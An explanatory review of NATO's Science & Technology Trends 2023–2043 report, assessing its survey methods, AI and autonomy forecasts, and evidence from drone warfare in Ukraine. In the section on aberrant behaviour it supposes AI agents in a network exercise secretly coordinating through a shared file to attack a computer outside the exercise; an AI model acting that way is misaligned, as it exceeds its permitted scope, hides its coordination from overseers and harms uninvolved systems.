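# NATO's Science & Technology Trends 2023–2043 on AI, autonomy and threats in the information domain

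## What the 2023 report is and how its evidence was gathered

The Science and Technology Organization (STO) is the research body of the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO), the military alliance of European and North American states. Every few years, the STO publishes an assessment of the technologies most likely to change military operations over the next two decades. The third, *Science & Technology Trends 2023-2043* (Reding, Martín Blanco and colleagues, 2023), came out in March 2023. It covers ten fields, from artificial intelligence (AI) and autonomous machines to hypersonic missiles and quantum sensors. NATO calls such fields emerging and disruptive technologies (EDTs).

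The five named authors worked in the STO's Office of the Chief Scientist at NATO headquarters in Brussels. They drew on a network of about 5,000 scientists, engineers and analysts in member and partner countries. They wrote for NATO's leaders and national governments, whom the STO must advise on new technology under its 2012 charter, but also hoped for a public discussion. A disclaimer at the front describes the contents as "considered advice" and not the official position of NATO or any government.

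Mircea Geoană, then NATO's Deputy Secretary General, launched Science & Technology Trends 2023–2043 in Brussels on 22 March 2023. According to NATO (2023), he said Russia's war in Ukraine proved that new technologies were changing how armies fight and win, and called for these technologies to be used responsibly and ethically.

The report has two volumes. In its *Highlights 2023*, NATO STO describes the first as an overview for policymakers and the second as a deeper analysis of each field. The evidence behind the report's judgements is in Volume 2, which contains the method, the survey results and an appendix on each technology. The main conclusion, according to the STO's summary, is that military technologies will become more intelligent, interconnected, decentralised and digital.

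That conclusion predates most of the evidence gathered for the 2023 edition. Reding and Eaton (2020) had already proposed almost the same four words in *Science & Technology Trends 2020-2040*, with "distributed" instead of "decentralised". Reding and colleagues acknowledge carrying the themes over and recommend treating the 2023 edition as an update. The series began in 2017, and NATO STO's *Science and Technology Macro Trends 2025–2045* succeeded the 2023 edition in April 2025.

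The list of technologies has grown, partly by political decision. NATO defence ministers approved seven in October 2019. The STO added materials in 2020, and the alliance's leaders adopted materials and energy at their Madrid summit in 2022. The STO then added electronics and electromagnetics on its own initiative, bringing the total to ten. Wilton Park, a British conference centre for international policy, records that NATO has since dropped data from the list because it regards the field as mature.

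### What the ratings measure

Each of the ten fields breaks down into "focus areas", 44 in all, and each area carries three ratings.

The first is a technology readiness level (TRL), a scale of maturity that NASA devised. At level 1, somebody has observed the basic principle. At level 4 the components work in a laboratory, at level 6 a prototype works in realistic conditions, and at level 9 the finished system has worked on real missions. In the 2023 ratings, for example, satellite communications are at 9 and quantum sensors at 3–4. The scale suits a single device with a specific job, but a focus area such as "advanced AI" covers many devices and programs at different stages. The report acknowledges that ratings for areas this broad will be "somewhat fuzzy".

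The second rating, for impact, uses a scale from Michael O'Hanlon's 2018 Brookings Institution study of military technology. An improvement of 10–50% in a defining quality such as speed, range, accuracy or cost counts as moderate, and one of 50–100% as high. Anything above that is revolutionary, as is any technology that makes possible what was previously impossible. For example, if a drone can fly 100 kilometres, a new battery that extends its range to 130 is a moderate improvement, while an increase to 170 is high and an increase to 220 is revolutionary.

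A 60% improvement is clear enough for a drone's range but much harder to define for "human-machine symbiosis", and Reding and colleagues themselves call the scale "somewhat subjective and imprecise". The survey charts also have no category for a technology that would make little difference. Of the 44 focus areas, 39 were rated high, five revolutionary and none moderate, so a "high" rating does little to distinguish one area from another. The "revolutionary" rating is more informative, and three of the five areas that received it belong to AI.

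The third rating is the horizon, which Reding and Eaton had explained as the time by which they expected a technology to be "fully mature". The 2023 volume doesn't formally define it, but charts the answers under the label "Maturity Expectation" and elsewhere equates full maturity with TRL 9. A horizon of 2030–2035 is therefore best read as the period in which respondents expected the technology to prove itself in real operations. Respondents chose from four bands: 2022–2025, 2025–2030, 2030–2035 and "2035 or (+)". The last band has no end date, so someone who expected a technology to mature in 2036 would have given the same answer as someone who expected it to mature in 2070. This matters for AI because two of its four areas fall into that band.

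The report also uses BLUE for the alliance's forces and RED for those of potential adversaries. In the appendix on space, for example, BLUE uses satellites to watch the battlefield and communicate, while RED develops ways to jam, dazzle or destroy them. The report treats the two unequally. Each appendix discusses BLUE under eight military capabilities and then covers RED separately. In the appendix on AI, the discussion of BLUE takes up about four pages and that of RED less than one.

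### Reading, asking, playing and counting

The authors had four main kinds of evidence, and each can bear a different weight.

Reding and colleagues first collected more than 4,000 articles, books, official documents and earlier forecasts, including work by the RAND Corporation, the US Congressional Research Service and consultancies such as Gartner and Deloitte. They also consulted almost a hundred "technology watch cards", short notes in which the STO's expert panels flag promising research, but they based their conclusions on open sources that outsiders can check. They found material through news aggregators and their own research, and because they set out no search terms or exclusion criteria, this was not a systematic review. The material is a good guide to what informed people expected in 2022 but a weaker guide to whether they were right, because forecasters draw on one another's work.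 The AI appendix, for instance, takes much of its account of future threats from a single American source, the 2021 report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence.

The STO then surveyed its own network from early September to the beginning of November 2022. About 8% of some 5,000 people replied, or roughly 400. The report describes this response rate as average for an external survey, although the people surveyed were members of the STO's network. Respondents rated only the technologies in which they had experience or interest.

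The charts allow a rough estimate of how many people gave the AI and autonomy ratings. On the question of impact, the axes for both fields run to 120, which is too high for a percentage. The charts therefore evidently count people, and no single answer about any area of AI or autonomy can have drawn many more than 120 of them. The axis for quantum technologies stops at 60 and the one for biotechnology at 40, so the AI and autonomy ratings probably had a broader base. Still, only a hundred or so people, out of a network of thousands, agreed on an answer.

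The authors call the result a "wisdom of the crowd" assessment. Such assessments work well when respondents' errors are independent and cancel out. But the people who chose to rate a technology were often those who work on it, and specialists may share a high opinion of their own field's importance, though they also know about obstacles that others don't. The survey is decent evidence of what defence researchers believed about the maturity of technologies they handle, but poorer evidence about military impact ten or fifteen years on. The tables also hide disagreement by giving a single rating per area, and the volume does not specify whether that rating is the average, the median or the most common answer.

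The third source was an online table-top exercise that the STO ran on 8 and 9 February 2021. In this kind of game, players talk through a military scenario and argue about how a given technology would change it. Reding and colleagues put attendance at over two hundred, while NATO STO's *2021 Highlights* gives "over 180 participants" in sixteen groups. The players came from the armed forces, government, procurement, universities and industry. The exercise used four scenarios, spanning collective defence, crisis management and cooperative security, and 27 cards, each describing a technology. Each group played through one scenario but considered all the technologies.

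A game can bring out uses and weaknesses that a scientist would miss at a desk. For example, an officer in the group may see at once that a sensor is useless without a radio link. But a game cannot test whether or when the technology will work. The STO also based the 27 cards on its 2020 report, so the players were mostly judging technologies that the STO had already picked out as important, though they could add "weak signals", early hints of something new.

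The last source was a count of scientific publications. The Office of the Chief Scientist worked with NATO's communications agency to build the Science & Technology Ecosystem Analysis Model (STEAM), which uses AI to sort research papers by topic, country and institution. It draws on over 7 million documents and 200 million abstracts. Its clearest finding on AI is that the subject's share of all EDT-related publications rose from about 8% in 2018 to about 14% in 2021.

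The authors describe STEAM's results as "more indicative than definitive", especially because it uses only English-language sources. This is a serious gap in a tool meant to compare countries. STEAM ranks the United States ahead of China in AI research, but nobody can tell from these data whether including Chinese-language work would narrow that lead, or by how much, or even reverse it. Publication counts also miss research that companies and armies don't publish.

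STEAM also evidently collected irrelevant papers, a problem the report does not discuss. Its common keywords for "counter-AI", the field of deceiving or disabling an opponent's AI systems and protecting one's own, include "coronavirus", "pandemic", "microbiome" and "mouse", which evidently came from medical papers written during the pandemic. Its keywords for space technology include "supernova", "black hole" and "dark matter", evidently from pure astronomy. STEAM shows counter-AI papers roughly tripling as a share of the total between 2018 and 2021, but some of that growth may come from papers about COVID-19.

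The appendices also contain "conjecture cards", short vignettes of possible futures, such as one with a working space elevator. The cards are meant to start discussions and are not evidence or forecasts.

### How much weight the ratings can bear

The report's four sources overlap a good deal, so their agreement is less convincing than it would be if they were separate. Reding and colleagues state that their impact ratings rest predominantly on the 2020 report and on the survey. The cards for the game and the themes of the main conclusion also came from the 2020 report. The 2020 impact ratings were based on earlier forecasts, workshops and the STO's technology watch. When the 2023 edition confirms something from 2020, it is therefore partly repeating the earlier judgement.

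The survey did add something new, and comparing the two editions where their focus areas roughly match is one way to see how much.

| Focus area | Reding and Eaton: TRL and horizon | Reding and colleagues: TRL and horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Space platforms | 6; 2025 | 9; 2022–2025 |
| Space sensors | 3; 2035 | 7–8; 2022–2025 |
| Hypersonic vehicles and propulsion | 5; 2025 | 5–6; 2030–2035 |
| Defences against hypersonic weapons | 3; 2030 | 3–4; 2030–2035 |

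The rating for space sensors rose from proof of concept to nearly finished product in three years, but the technology did not advance that far. Satellites were taking military pictures long before 2020. The 2020 ratings probably referred to future sensors, while the people who answered the later survey were thinking of those already in orbit. Hypersonic vehicles were expected to mature at least five years later than in the previous edition, though their readiness rating hardly changed. Some of this may reflect real news about test programmes. But shifts this large, in both directions, suggest that a rating depends heavily on who gives it and how they understand the label. The difference between two editions is therefore an unreliable measure of progress, and a five-year band may not be accurate to within five years.

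Timing is the other weakness, and for AI it is the bigger one. The survey closed about four weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that introduced the wider public to large language models, on 30 November 2022. By then the game was almost two years old, the STEAM figures on AI stopped at 2021, and NATO STO's *Artificial Intelligence Review* (2022), on which the AI appendix draws, dated from August. The authors were still consulting sources in late January 2023 and made many of the report's illustrations with Stable Diffusion, a program that turns text into pictures, so they knew about generative AI, but the experts had given their ratings just before its public breakthrough.

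The authors deserve credit for publishing enough to make these criticisms possible. They name their sources, give the response rate, print the charts and admit the main faults of STEAM. *A Critical View Of NATO's Science And Technology Trends 2025–2045*, an outside critique of the successor report, lists "methodological opacity" among that report's failings, a charge that would be harder to sustain against the second volume of the 2023 report.

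### Who used it

The STO intended the report as a foundation for NATO's technology strategy, its planning of future forces and its research programmes. The clearest sign of use outside the organisation is the Future War, Strategy and Technology Conference of October 2023. Its organisers designed it specifically to complement the STO's report (Wilton Park, 2023), with a programme covering AI, cyber operations, quantum computing and adversarial machine learning, the study of how to fool AI systems. That April, the conference's director had called the report "excellent" in The Alphen Group's *NATO Technology Trends 2023-2043* (2023). The same piece advertised the conference and noted NATO's support for it, so the praise was not entirely independent.

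The report's link to military planning is less clear. Allied Command Transformation, the NATO command responsible for preparing the alliance's future forces, had supported the STO's research. Its *Strategic Foresight Analysis 2023* (2024) also looks ahead to 2043 and aims to give the allies a shared baseline for thinking about the future. The common end date is consistent with coordination between the two bodies but does not establish that the planners relied on the STO's ratings. The report's most certain user is the STO itself, which built the 2025 edition on it.

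## Machine learning and generative models: the experts' forecasts and the record since

AI is the first of the ten technologies in Volume 2, and its appendix runs to 18 pages. Reding and colleagues define AI broadly, as systems that analyse their surroundings and act with some independence to reach a goal, which includes search engines as well as self-driving trucks. They say AI's value lies in its "predictive capabilities", such as judging the type of aircraft from a radar echo. Large language models also predict, choosing one likely word after another, but people use them to produce things such as essays, plans and computer code. The appendix has much more on AI that recognises and forecasts than on AI that generates content.

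### Three waves of AI

Science & Technology Trends 2023–2043 sorts the history of AI into three waves. In the first, experts wrote the rules by hand, for example "if the engine runs hotter than this, order an inspection". Such a program reasons well within its rules but does not learn. Second-wave programs learn statistical patterns from examples. After training on thousands of labelled photographs of tanks and trucks, a program can label a new photograph, but it reasons poorly about what the photograph shows. The third wave, "contextual adaptation", combines the strengths of the first two. A third-wave system would recognise the tank, notice that it stands on a museum lawn, and explain why it is no threat. The report's own examples are autonomous vehicles and cyber agents.

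*Science & Technology Trends 2023–2043* doesn't apply the scheme consistently. It places deep learning, which trains networks of many layers of simple computing units, in both the second and third waves. Reding and Eaton had placed it only in the third.

Large language models also fit the scheme badly. Their method belongs to the second wave, because they learn statistical patterns from huge amounts of text, but their abilities are closer to those of the third, since they follow context and can explain an answer. Much of that ability came from training ever larger second-wave systems, without the hand-written logic that the third wave was expected to bring back.

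### Little on generative models

Reding and colleagues write that AI had developed "rapidly and in surprising directions" since 2020, but they give generative models very little space. Text-to-image synthesis is fourteenth in a list of fifteen promising applications. In a few sentences elsewhere, they say language processing is at human level, without naming a test, and present image generation as the next step. They call generative AI one of the field's most challenging areas and discuss synthetic text, audio and video mainly as tools of disinformation.

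The appendix doesn't use the term "large language model". It mentions the transformer, the network design behind ChatGPT, once, in brackets under recurrent neural networks, the older design that it largely replaced. Quaternion-valued networks, a specialised technique, have their own entries in two lists.

If software could handle language as well as people do, it would greatly affect military headquarters, where much of the work is reading and writing. The appendix doesn't discuss these effects. The closest it comes is a line, carried over from the 2020 edition, about virtual assistants similar to Siri and Alexa.

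Unfamiliarity can't be the whole explanation, since the authors used Stable Diffusion 2.1 to illustrate the volume. The experience of the STO's network probably mattered more. The 2022 review of NATO STO's AI research sorted a decade of projects into seven areas, including surveillance, predictive maintenance, training simulations and unmanned vehicles, but not generative AI. A considerable share of the work went into surveillance and reconnaissance. Experience with tasks such as finding submarines and classifying radar images prepared the network's experts to judge that kind of AI, but probably helped them less with generative models.

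### The ratings and the record

The survey of the STO's network produced four ratings for AI. The table's last column shows the nearest equivalent in the 2020 edition, which used slightly different labels.

| Focus area | Impact | TRL | Horizon | 2020 edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI | Revolutionary | 3–4 | 2035 or (+) | Revolutionary; TRL 4; 2030 |
| Applications | High | 5–6 | 2025–2030 | Revolutionary; TRL 6; 2030 |
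| Counter-AI | Revolutionary | 3–4 | 2030–2035 | Not rated |
| Human-machine symbiosis | Revolutionary | 3–4 | 2035 or (+) | High; TRL 4; 2035 |

Respondents expected advanced AI (first row) to more than double some military quality or make possible something previously impossible. They judged its maturity to be between a proof of concept and working laboratory components, and did not expect it to be proven in real operations until at least twelve years after the report's publication.

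In 2020 the STO expected advanced algorithms to mature by 2030. The later survey pushed that date back by at least five years and lowered the expected impact of applications from revolutionary to high. New labels and different raters may explain part of the change, but the experts had still grown more cautious about AI by the time ChatGPT came out.

By April 2025, according to NATO STO's successor report, language models could easily write highly persuasive text, and a person needed only minimal effort to make it look fully human-made. A conjecture card in the 2023 appendix had imagined a future in which "AI are co-authors and may hold patents". Two years later, the STO expected generative AI to transform how scientists do research. The 2023 ratings had not indicated such rapid change.

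For two reasons, this comparison is too loose to show that the experts were simply wrong about advanced AI.

The appendix defines advanced AI by its methods and does not name a task that would show it had arrived. Its list of "critical areas of research" begins with linear algebra and linear regression, which are far older than computers, and goes on to neural networks and reinforcement learning. Some items were in everyday use long before 2023 and others had hardly left the laboratory, so nobody can say when the collection as a whole becomes mature. If the STO had asked when an AI agent would complete a professional's project unaided, readers could later have judged the answers right or wrong.

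TRL 9 in this setting requires success in real military operations. Unlike AI used in an office, a military system may have to cope with jammed radio links and false data planted by an enemy, and work across the armed forces of 32 countries. Reding and colleagues also point out that military AI often lacks suitable training data. A model can therefore do civilian work very well and still need years before an army can rely on it. Respondents probably underestimated how soon advanced AI would become capable, but it is not yet clear whether their date for its proven military use is right.

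The row on applications is easier to defend. Two years after the ratings appeared, NATO STO's own scientists wrote that AI was already giving military leaders real-time decision support in operations, though they named no system in that passage. They also mentioned a smartphone application that the US Army uses to identify military equipment in combat areas. Both fit a horizon of 2025–2030, but the scientists still expected human-machine symbiosis to come from the next generation of AI.

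### Brittleness, over-reliance and aberrant behaviour

Reding and colleagues were more perceptive about how AI fails than about how fast it would improve.

The experts call a system brittle if it performs well in familiar conditions but can break down when the settings, data or situation change. For instance, an image classifier trained on photographs of vehicles from summer exercises may miss the same vehicles under snow. Newer systems are much more adaptable, but they can still misinterpret an unfamiliar situation. A model trained only on simulated computer networks, for example, might mistake a real network for another simulation.

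People also tend to over-rely on machines, accepting an answer because a machine gave it, a habit known as automation bias. *Science & Technology Trends 2023–2043* warns that commanders, politicians and operators who don't understand a system's flaws may trust it when they shouldn't, or distrust it when it is right. Brittleness makes this worse because users tend to stop checking a system that almost always works, and then miss its rare failures.

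The third weakness, "aberrant behaviour", is conduct that a system's designers did not anticipate. Reding and colleagues treat it both as a strength, because a machine may find a strategy no human would have thought of, and as "a significant potential liability". They discuss it only in the part of the appendix about adversaries. They argue that an opponent with fewer legal and ethical limits might field weapons whose behaviour is unpredictable and inexplicable, and that such weapons would be formidable.

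*Science & Technology Trends 2023–2043* attributes aberrant behaviour and four other threats to the National Security Commission's 2021 report. But Reding and Eaton had published four of the five, including aberrant behaviour, in almost the same words in March 2020. The warning about aberrant behaviour was therefore the STO's own, and the 2023 edition added no new evidence for it.

Suppose an army tells a group of AI agents to test the defences of a practice network. The agents discover that they can pass messages through a shared file, and they use it to plan an attack on a computer outside the exercise. Cooperation that their designers hadn't planned could be an advantage in war, but attacking an uninvolved computer is a liability.

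The alliance's own systems could also behave as in this example. Reding and colleagues warned in 2023 of aberrant behaviour in the weapons of a less scrupulous opponent. In 2025 NATO STO observed that private companies drive most defence innovation and that adversaries may easily obtain the same technology. A military that buys its AI on that market has reason to apply the 2023 warning to its own systems.

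### The winter that has not come

Reding and colleagues also warned of a possible "AI winter in 5-10 years". An AI winter is a period when funding and interest collapse because the technology has disappointed people. They cite the 2020 report as the source of the warning, but its AI appendix attributes the concern to "several authors" and gives no date.

The two editions also give different reasons for a possible AI winter. The 2020 edition cites concern that research was reaching a plateau. The 2023 edition's explanation is harder to follow. One sentence attributes a winter to "the application of divergence methods", a term the report doesn't define, and another passage links it to opaque systems and the loss of trust.

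In its 2025 report, NATO STO described a surge in the use of AI within a year and expected significant further advances, which does not support the idea of a plateau. An AI winter caused by distrust is harder to rule out, because the same report describes trust in science and institutions as declining in many regions, with AI speeding the decline. It is too early to call the warning false, since its window, counted from 2023, runs from 2028 to 2033.

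### General AI, in passing

The 2023 edition contains less than its predecessor on general AI, meaning AI that matches people across the whole range of mental work. Three years earlier, Reding and Eaton had called such a system "potentially impossible" and unlikely within twenty years. The 2023 edition drops that forecast without replacing it. It lists general AI among its keywords and describes it as the direction in which the third wave is heading. One sentence notes that brain-like computer chips could open a path to general AI, with "attendant concerns about the long-term implications", which the report doesn't spell out. The idea also appears on a conjecture card, in which AI has surpassed the capabilities of humanity.

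The older forecast runs to 2040, so it is too early to judge. The 2023 edition's weakness is that it gives planners no judgement to dispute. A twenty-year outlook should have included a page on what NATO should do if general AI arrived, even if its arrival was unlikely.

### The 2025 revision and its critics

The successor report came out on 9 April 2025, and NATO put the "race for Artificial Intelligence (AI) and quantum superiority" among its six main trends. The STO's scientists now judged AI and quantum technology to be less predictable and more disruptive in the long run than other fields of similar breadth, such as autonomy, and their review of the state of AI did not mention an AI winter. Generative AI, which the 2023 report barely mentioned, appeared in the chapters on research and on public trust. The STO also noted that AI had played a central part in the 2024 Nobel Prizes for physics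 and chemistry.

The STO's 2023 publication count had ranked the United States ahead of China in AI research. The new report found that from 2019 to 2023 China had overtaken the United States in highly cited papers in all five AI-related fields that the United States used to lead. The STO still considered the United States the leader in AI technology and innovation.

Over-reliance on AI, earlier treated as a problem of individual operators, became a strategic concern. The scientists warned that relying too heavily on AI for decisions could escalate a battle unintentionally, and that armed forces could become too dependent on the private companies that supply the technology. They still gave general AI a single sentence, saying that its effects will be "even more revolutionary" if somebody develops it.

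These are better judgements about AI, but they are harder to check. The 2025 report no longer rates individual technologies. Instead, a chart places each of the six broad trends on a timeline and on an impact scale from 0 to 10, so the public volume doesn't show whether the STO still expects advanced AI to mature after 2035. A second volume, with recommendations on technology for future warfare, is classified.

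*A Critical View Of NATO's Science And Technology Trends 2025–2045*, published in The Defence Horizon Journal, objects that the STO doesn't disclose how many experts it surveyed, how it chose them or what part AI played in analysing the documents. The objection is sound, since the note on method fills less than a page and mentions "AI-enabled tools" without explaining what they did. The critique acknowledges that limited time and resources may be to blame, and a short report for senior leaders has less room for method than a technical volume. But neither reason explains why the report leaves out the number of people surveyed, since including it would have taken only one line.

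The charge of technological determinism is weaker. According to the critique, the STO portrays innovation as an outside force acting on politics, as shown by its claim that critical technologies will shape geopolitical competition. But the same sentence continues, "simultaneously, geopolitical competition will fuel future S&T development". The STO also discusses how export controls, energy supplies, education and regulation affect technology, so influence runs both ways in its account, though it gives culture and public institutions less attention than the critique calls for.

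The critique also faults the STO for neglecting sudden breaks with the past, such as the arrival of artificial superintelligence. Its scholarship is careless in places, with footnotes that date the 2025 report to 2023 and cite an article on quantum computing in India to support a point about scenario planning. But it is right that the STO neglects superintelligence, which gets only one conditional sentence even though its arrival would upset the STO's other forecasts more than any other event.

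## Autonomous weapons, logistics and human control: the literature and the evidence of war

After discussing software, Appendix B of Volume 2 covers robotics and autonomous systems (RAS), a label for machines such as drones, driverless trucks and crewless ships, some of which can fire weapons. Reding and colleagues expect these machines to share many of AI's strengths and weaknesses, including its brittleness.

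### Automation and autonomy

An automated machine performs a fixed set of functions, while a person decides what it should do or finishes the job. An autonomous machine pursues a goal by choosing its own course of action from stored knowledge and sensor data. Suppose a drone is carrying medicine to an outpost and smoke hides the landing site. An automated drone would keep to its programmed route and fail, or wait for orders, while an autonomous one would look for another place to land or turn back.

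Semi-autonomous systems lie in between. They link enough automated functions to carry out a task without an operator's input. A semi-autonomous medicine drone might take off, fly, land and return unaided, but call for an operator when it meets the smoke.

Reding and colleagues want a clear distinction between automation and autonomy, but they note that no agreed definition exists and decline to join the debate. Their own descriptions of autonomy are inconsistent. The definition at the start of the appendix requires a system to compose and choose among courses of action in uncertain situations, but a later passage describes autonomy as performing "pre-defined operations" without an operator, which would include an old cruise missile on a programmed route.

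The appendix also borrows a six-level scale, from 0 (a human driver does everything) to 5 (the vehicle needs no driver). It expands the scale's initials, SAE, as "System Autonomy Entrusted", but the scale comes from SAE International, formerly the Society of Automotive Engineers, and describes cars. It suits weapons poorly. A drone may fly itself to the battlefield and still leave the choice of target to a person, and a single level for the whole machine would hide that difference, which is the most important one.

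Reding and colleagues conclude that full autonomy may be a long-term goal, but that semi-autonomous systems will affect operations more in the short and medium term. They cite no study for this judgement, though the appendix gives reasons for it. Autonomous systems adapt badly to unstructured and unfamiliar surroundings because they are poor at predicting what will happen next. The uncrewed weapons in service were remotely controlled, and uncrewed systems often required more people and put a greater mental load on them. The limited autonomy in recent systems was not intelligent enough to reduce either burden. Reding and colleagues looked to more advanced AI for abilities that did not yet exist, such as operating underwater vehicles for months without human intervention.

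The NATO Parliamentary Assembly, made up of legislators from member countries, took a similar view in *Developing Future Capabilities* (2023). It found that "very few, if any" fully autonomous systems existed, but expected technical progress to make them possible.

### The survey's ratings

Reding and colleagues report three ratings for this field from the STO's survey, on the same scales as those for AI.

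| Focus area | Horizon | TRL | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhanced RAS | 2025–2030 | 5–6 | High |
| Counter-RAS | 2030–2035 | 3–4 | High |
| Human-machine teaming | 2030–2035 | 3–4 | High |

Counter-RAS means detecting and defeating an opponent's uncrewed systems. Respondents expected it to mature about five years later than enhanced RAS, so they foresaw a period in which drones would be ahead of the defences against them.

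Respondents to the same survey gave "human-machine symbiosis" a higher impact and a later horizon than human-machine teaming, although the two subjects are nearly identical. They may have thought working with a robot was an easier problem than working with an AI adviser, but the labels may also have influenced their answers.

### Swarms, wingmen and the speed of combat

A swarm is a group of machines that coordinate with one another without a central controller. Researchers model swarms on social insects, wolf packs and the mobbing behaviour of flies. Each machine follows basic instructions and reacts to its neighbours, and together they search an area or surround a target.

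Reding and colleagues see two main military uses for swarms. A swarm could saturate an enemy's defences, or it could protect something valuable with large numbers of expendable sentinels. If 50 cheap drones attack a base that has 20 interceptor missiles, at least 30 get through even if every missile hits. But swarms need good communications, which an enemy can try to jam. An enemy could also saturate NATO's defences in the same way, and Reding and colleagues acknowledge that existing countermeasures cope poorly with large numbers of small, cheap machines.

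A "loyal wingman" is a larger uncrewed aircraft that accompanies a crewed one. The pilot directs several of them and can send them, rather than another pilot, towards the most dangerous targets. Reding and colleagues think the same arrangement could work for ships and land vehicles. They also describe two projects at DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. LongShot would produce an air-launched drone that fires missiles, and Gunslinger would produce a cruise missile armed with a gun. Both rely heavily on AI to recognise and engage targets.

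The appendix nevertheless finds that human judgement in targeting and firing was "still the main operating concept". This describes practice in 2023, and other passages give reasons to doubt that it would last. Combat between robotic vehicles may be too fast for human control, and the authors expect fights between swarms to use AI across the whole "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to destroying it. A person who has half a second to approve each shot can't exercise much judgement. A commander could instead decide beforehand where, when and against what a swarm may fight, but the appendix doesn't examine whether that would count as human control.

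The technology is also hard to restrict. Much of what an autonomous weapon needs comes from machines built for peaceful uses, which don't attract the same ethical objections. Software that helps a delivery robot recognise a pedestrian could help a weapon find one. According to Reding and colleagues, current policies separate offensive autonomous weapons from defensive ones. Their example of a defensive system is a crewless ship that hunts submarines, but a submarine's crew might consider that ship offensive.

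### Supplies and repairs

Logistics gets less space than weapons, although some of the appendix's most practical forecasts are about it. Reding and colleagues thought existing technology might be good enough for uncrewed vehicles to bring food and ammunition to troops "under well-defined circumstances". They had in mind small loads near the front, where drivers are most at risk. They also expected autonomous machines to help in warehouses and, combined with 3D printing, to supply isolated units with parts made on the spot.

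Reding and colleagues also described how AI could speed up supply planning and forecast repairs. They expected NATO to adopt such tools early because businesses have similar problems. The repair forecasts would use a digital twin, a computer model of a particular machine that sensors keep up to date. If the twin of a helicopter's gearbox indicates unusual wear, mechanics can order the part and replace it before the gearbox fails.

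That argument is sound for a depot in peacetime but weaker in war, when machines wear out in unusual ways, sensors get damaged and the enemy destroys spare parts. The forecast about delivery vehicles has proved more accurate. Ukrainian units now use ground robots to carry supplies to the front and bring back the wounded, though people still control many of these robots remotely.

### The evidence from Saudi Arabia and Ukraine

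Most of the appendix rests on research papers and earlier forecasts, but it also refers to two conflicts.

Science & Technology Trends 2023–2043 cites the September 2019 attack on Saudi oil facilities as evidence that limited swarming was already within reach of non-state groups. It attributes the attack to the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen. The Houthis claimed responsibility, but the United States and Saudi Arabia blamed Iran, which denied it. If Iran was behind the attack, it is little guide to what a movement without a state's resources can do. The attack is also weak evidence of swarming, because drones launched at the right times can arrive together without coordinating in flight.

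The war in Ukraine is better evidence, though more about drones than about autonomy. Reding and colleagues rightly called uncrewed systems an integral part of the war, citing their use for reconnaissance and strikes. But a drone that a soldier steers by video link does not need autonomy. The war's first year showed that such drones were useful, but not how soon they would operate without a soldier.

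By 2026 machines had become even more important. Livingstone (2026), in *‘We don’t have infantry’*, described how Ukraine increasingly relied on them to hold the front line because Russia had far more soldiers. Both armies were flying drones with AI by October, according to Kakissis (2026), in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, warned that AI could lead decisions on the battlefield as soon as 2027. As a wartime leader, he had an interest in conveying urgency, but he also had unusually good access to the facts. The same month Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reported that ground robots were becoming more autonomous and that, by Ukraine's account, Russia had fielded a fast reconnaissance drone with AI and obstacle avoidance.

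On 2 December 2026 Russia struck Kyiv with drones that had an autonomous guidance system. Kryzhanivska writes that Russia began developing such systems in 2023 and now has drones and cruise missiles that navigate without satellites. Some designs can also find, select and strike targets without an operator. A drone that recognises landmarks to reach a power station can do without satellite navigation, but it replaces its operator only if it also decides which building to hit. The reported strike on Kyiv does not establish that the drones chose their own targets. Analysts suspect that a recent series of daytime attacks, which are less efficient than those at night, served to train and calibrate autonomous systems for later use.

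Activists at the United Nations (UN) talks in November said that armed drones able to strike independently had been used in select instances but not widely deployed, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). They gave no count, and a reliable one would be hard to produce because the wreckage doesn't show whether a person or a program chose the target. Still, activists who want a ban have little reason to understate the spread of these weapons, which makes their estimate more credible.

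The STO's judgement about semi-autonomous systems has held up well so far. Its suggestion that full autonomy was a distant goal has proved less accurate, at least for the narrow task of finding and hitting a target. One reason appears in the appendix on AI, where the STO warned that RED might use AI along the whole kill chain "as a response to a loss of communications". Jamming cuts the link between a drone and its operator, but a drone that can complete the attack alone does not need that link.

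The counter-RAS rating looks too cautious about defences against single drones, which have already worked in real operations, years before 2030. Kryzhanivska has also reported that a Ukrainian laser, Blysk, shot down a jet-powered Russian attack drone, and that Ukraine's largest private delivery company now shoots down Shaheds, the Iranian-designed drones that Russia sends against Ukrainian cities. The survey's single label also covered defence against coordinated swarms, which is harder.

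### Human control, trust and testing

Reding and colleagues regard "meaningful human control" as a precondition for getting value from AI and autonomy, and ask planners to keep considering what level of control and accountability is appropriate. They don't define "meaningful". A useful definition must specify at least what the operator needs to know, how long they have to decide and whether they can stop the machine afterwards.

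The authors identify the handover between machine and operator as a difficult part of the problem. A machine that usually works alone must recognise when it needs a person, and they report that autonomous systems, especially those in cars, are still weak at judging urgency. They also ask when the machine should take over from an operator whose input it has reason to distrust. An exhausted soldier, for example, may steer a vehicle into danger. But a machine with the authority to overrule its operator is under less human control, and the appendix does not resolve that conflict.

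They call trust the "Achilles heel of human-machine teaming" and see explanation as central to building it. A system should be able to show how it reached an assessment and what its limits are. For example, a program that labels a vehicle as a rocket launcher might highlight the tubes on the roof, so that an analyst could notice if they were actually drainpipes. It might also report that it was trained on few pictures taken in fog.

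A program can give a plausible explanation for a wrong answer, which can lead people to trust it when they shouldn't. Nobody has time to read explanations during a fight between swarms, so trust in fast combat has to come mainly from testing beforehand.

Reding and colleagues therefore want NATO to set common procedures for verification, validation and accreditation. Verification checks that developers built a system as specified, validation checks that it works for its intended purpose, and accreditation is the formal approval to use it. The procedures would apply to AI that supports operational decisions, before the alliance uses it in operations, and eventually to all AI systems. A common standard helps when one country's drones pass targets to another country's artillery, because the gunners need to know how carefully the drones have been tested.

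Systems that keep learning are the hardest to accredit. If NATO approves a drone in May and by July it has changed its behaviour in response to data from the front, the program in use is no longer the one that was approved. Testing it again after every change would be slow, and freezing it would give up the advantage of learning. *Science & Technology Trends 2023–2043* recognises that agility must be balanced against accreditation and calls for tools that check reliability in real time, but it doesn't propose a pass mark or say who should do the testing.

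### Rivals with fewer limits

Reding and colleagues worry that NATO's opponents (RED), "with fewer ethical and legal bounds", will gain speed by letting AI act where the alliance insists on human involvement. The worry is reasonable, because NATO's rules don't bind its opponents, but it can be used to argue for dropping those rules. It also depends on the assumption that fewer limits make a better weapon. A drone that attacks the wrong vehicles wastes ammunition and may hit its own side, so some of the care that ethics requires also makes military sense.

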